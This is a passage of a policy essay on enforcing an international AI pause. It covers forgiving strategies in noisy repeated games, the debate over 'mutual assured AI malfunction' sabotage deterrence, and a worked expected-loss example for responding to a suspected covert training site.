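**Force** can delay a programme and make it harder to observe. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack pushed Iraq into a larger and more secret effort to build a nuclear weapon.

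### Forgiving errors

Retaliation can do as much damage as cheating when the parties make mistakes. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player using *tit for tat* complies first and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose both sides use this rule and A races once by mistake. B races in the next round, A races in the round after, and they keep alternating until another mistake interrupts the pattern. With the payoffs used above, any steady error rate, however small, eventually lowers each side's average from 3 to 2.

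Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared three ways of stopping such feuds:

- *Generous tit for tat* sometimes complies when ordinary tit for tat would retaliate.
- *Contrite tit for tat* does not retaliate when the other side punishes it for its own mistake.
- *Pavlov* repeats its last choice after a good payoff and switches after a bad one.

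They entered these in a computer tournament against the 63 rules from an earlier contest that Axelrod had run, and gave every choice a 1% chance of being reversed. They also ran an ecological simulation, in which successful rules became more common over the generations. Generosity did very well against opponents that had not adapted to errors. Contrition did even better against opponents that had, because it restored cooperation quickly without leaving itself open to exploitation. Pavlov did well only against some opponents.

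The payoffs above show the same advantage. If two generous players each forgive 10% of violations and err 1% of the time, they average about 2.83. Two contrite players average about 2.96, because a mistake disrupts cooperation for only two rounds, one for the error and one for the punishment.

If one of its companies broke an AI limit without permission, a contrite government would admit the breach, shut down the cluster and accept a temporary matching step by the other side without retaliating. But Wu and Axelrod studied errors in carrying out a choice, and a false alarm is an error in perceiving the other side's choice. If A wrongly believes that B cheated, A considers its own retaliation justified. B knows that it complied, so it sees an unprovoked breach and retaliates too. Neither believes it has done anything wrong, so neither is contrite. Contrition therefore needs a shared record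 of who did what, but generosity can end a feud that began with a misreading.

In a student thesis, *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, Timmermans (2021) found that the rules that do best under noise are generally the most forgiving, which also makes them easier to exploit. The danger is small for ordinary violations, because with the payoffs above, a player gains by cheating a generous rival only if the rival forgives more than two thirds of violations.

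The danger is much greater if one unanswered breach settles the contest. Suppose, as before, that complying for ever is worth 30 and that a cheat gets 13 in total if its rival races from the next year on. If the rival forgives 10% of breaches, cheating is worthwhile only if a forgiven breach is worth more than 183. If it forgives a third, the threshold falls to 64. A government that believes a decisive lead in AI would give it control of the future might well value the lead that highly. The victim also has no later round in which to be stricter. Negotiators could therefore base forgiveness on the size of the breach, tolerating a training run slightly over a low limit but not a hidden cluster that could reach the dangerous level.

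### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. It calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. A superintelligence could threaten other states' survival whether or not the state that built it kept control, so those states have reason to stop the project before it succeeds. They could begin by covertly spoiling training runs, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. A state that expects its project to be sabotaged has less reason to start it.

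Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to act first. MAIM therefore does not need a treaty, and Barnett and Scher think some version of it may arise by default. They cite the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. These precedents are imperfect because Germany was already at war with the Allies, and Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the United States.

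Critics doubt that such a threat would be clear enough, or effective enough, to deter.

**The line is unclear.** Hendrycks's main example of a line is an *intelligence recursion*, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is roughly the last point at which anyone could react, and that companies approach it gradually, through ordinary improvements in programming. It also says the plan is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

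Progress in AI is hard to see. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because its progress came from better algorithms rather than more chips. Conversely, American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a sprint toward superintelligence. If each side fears that the other will soon attack on such evidence, each has a reason to attack first. Spying for signs of danger also looks much like spying to steal the technology.

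**Attacks may fail or escalate.** Developers can restore a damaged training run from a saved copy. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two series of tabletop exercises, sabotage slowed both countries without stopping either. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that non-nuclear attacks carry a nuclear risk too, noting that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

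**A rival can harden or hide its sites.** Wildeford and Delaney mention underground data centres and training spread over many locations. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over a race but accepts that such defences could make deterrence unstable. If projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, states could threaten only missile strikes.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to act. Hardening a project would cost money, slow the project down, and warn everyone else of its owner's intentions. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact threshold. Nobody knows precisely which cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a military response,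 yet no rival has shut the grid down.

The reply about the race is persuasive when there is no agreement. It matters less to governments that already have one and must choose how to enforce it, since they could threaten to restart their own work instead of attacking anybody. The comparison with the power grid is weaker. Both sides would notice a sudden blackout, even if neither knew what would follow, but the gradual automation of research has no comparable moment.

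In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, taking the United States as leader and China as saboteur. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone built superintelligence. If so, Delaney gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that America would back down. Delaney multiplies these to get 25% and describes the result as the chance of a delay of six months or more. But by Delaney's definitions, the first two steps are enough for such a delay, so its chance is 42%, and 25% is the chance that America also backs down.

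The proposal has become more modest under criticism. A commenter defending the paper on Wildeford and Delaney's article conceded that it could have been clearer about whether the regime was a prediction or a recommendation. Hendrycks and Khoja now present sabotage as a way to hold off a dangerous race for some years, until states can verify each other's restraint. They also accept that a line at recursion may be too late, in which case inspections could support earlier lines. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in data centres. That is close to an ordinary restraint agreement backed by force, as in Plan A's scheme for destroying new chips if the deal collapses.

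An agreement would answer some of the objections, because negotiators would have agreed where the line is and inspectors would know where the declared data centres are. But a state cannot bomb a site it has not found, so the threat of bombing is least useful against a covert programme, which is the greatest danger to an agreement.

### Preparing for a late discovery

The nuclear test moratorium that began in 1958 shows how a lack of preparation can delay a response. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and exploded its first bomb on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States conducted an underground test within two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union resumed testing. When the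 Senate considered the partial test ban in 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on four safeguards, one of which was to keep the facilities needed to resume atmospheric tests promptly.

To be able to restart quickly, a government that has paused AI development could keep a trained team, a reserved cluster and a saved copy of its last model, and decide in advance who may order a restart. In Gan's model, a government restarts after a finding only if recovering its position is worth the added cost and risk. The same preparations would also let a government break out of the agreement quickly. The parties could lower that risk by putting the saved model and the reserved cluster under joint seals, which either party could break to resume work, but not without the other noticing.

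Defensive work can make a missed violation less harmful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, to avoid disaster whether or not the United States gets advanced AI first. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and invest in cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and disaster recovery. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, so that no single lead would be decisive. If he is right, a government that finds a violation late will usually still have time to respond, but resilience may not be enough if a single lead could be decisive.

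Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure to protect it from attack, but this would weaken verification because a country that hides data centres looks as though it is cheating. Fixing software flaws and improving hospitals' emergency plans do not have this drawback and are useful even if nobody violates the agreement.

Shared safety research is another form of preparation, because a forced restart is less dangerous if developers know more about controlling what they build. In Gan's example, each year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. But sharing the results also makes cheating safer. With the earlier payoffs, in which catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, cutting the risk from 20% to 8% would turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. Governments would still be better off with the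 lower risk, but they would need stronger monitoring.

### A breach that is 40% likely

Suppose two countries have paused AI development, and one discovers an undeclared building in the other that uses enough power for 5,000 advanced chips. The discovering country's analysts think there is a 40% chance that the building houses forbidden training. They cannot tell how old such a programme would be, and consider any age up to 12 months equally likely. A violator needs nine months to gain a decisive lead, and the discovering country needs two months to restart its own programme. A restart ordered today would therefore be in time only if the forbidden programme is at most seven months old. If the programme exists, the chance of that is 58%.

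Suppose a country that discovers a real breach loses 100 units if it responds too late or not at all, and 20 if it responds in time. It loses 30 if it ends the agreement over an innocent building. The country could instead demand an inspection within a month and meanwhile do half the work of restarting, without training anything, at a loss of 2. Suppose also that the inspection would confirm 80% of real breaches and wrongly confirm a breach in 5% of innocent cases, and that the country would restart only after a confirmation.

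| Choice today | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 |
| Restart at once | 39 |
| Inspect and prepare, then restart if inspectors confirm a breach | 28 |

Inspection does much better because it avoids most needless restarts and, thanks to the preparation, adds no delay. The month of inspection and the remaining month of restarting take the same two months as restarting at once. Without preparation, the chance of restarting in time would fall from 58% to 50%. The country can also easily reverse the preparation by sending its teams home and letting the other side check that it trained nothing.

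In this example, a restart is better than doing nothing once the probability of a breach exceeds 39%. The losses above assume that the other government lets the inspectors in. Suppose instead that a guilty government would refuse 75% of the time and an innocent one, protecting other secrets, 25% of the time. If the country also restarts after a refusal, its expected loss from trying an inspection first rises only from 28 to 29. Agreeing to the inspection is then itself some evidence of innocence, and the possible results lead to different next steps:

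| Result | Probability of a breach | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors find no forbidden work | 4% | Stand down, and ask for a sealed power meter at the site |
| The other government refuses | 67% | Suspend benefits and resume work in stages, with an offer to stop if inspectors get in |
| Inspectors confirm forbidden training | 78% | Resume work fully, and demand the model, its copies and its records |

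Evidence of a violation's age could change how soon the country must respond. If shipping records prove that the chips arrived three months ago, the country has four months before it must begin to restart, even if it has not prepared, so it can inspect again after a doubtful result. If electricity records show ten months of heavy use, a restart may come too late to prevent the lead. The priority would then be to protect networks and weapons from whatever the programme may have produced, while still restarting to limit the damage.

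None of these findings is enough to justify bombing the building. Even after a confirmation, there is more than a one in five chance that the building is innocent, and the other side may already have copied a finished model elsewhere. A government considering force would need evidence that the dangerous system was still unfinished, that destroying this site would stop its development, and that the other side was unlikely to respond with war.
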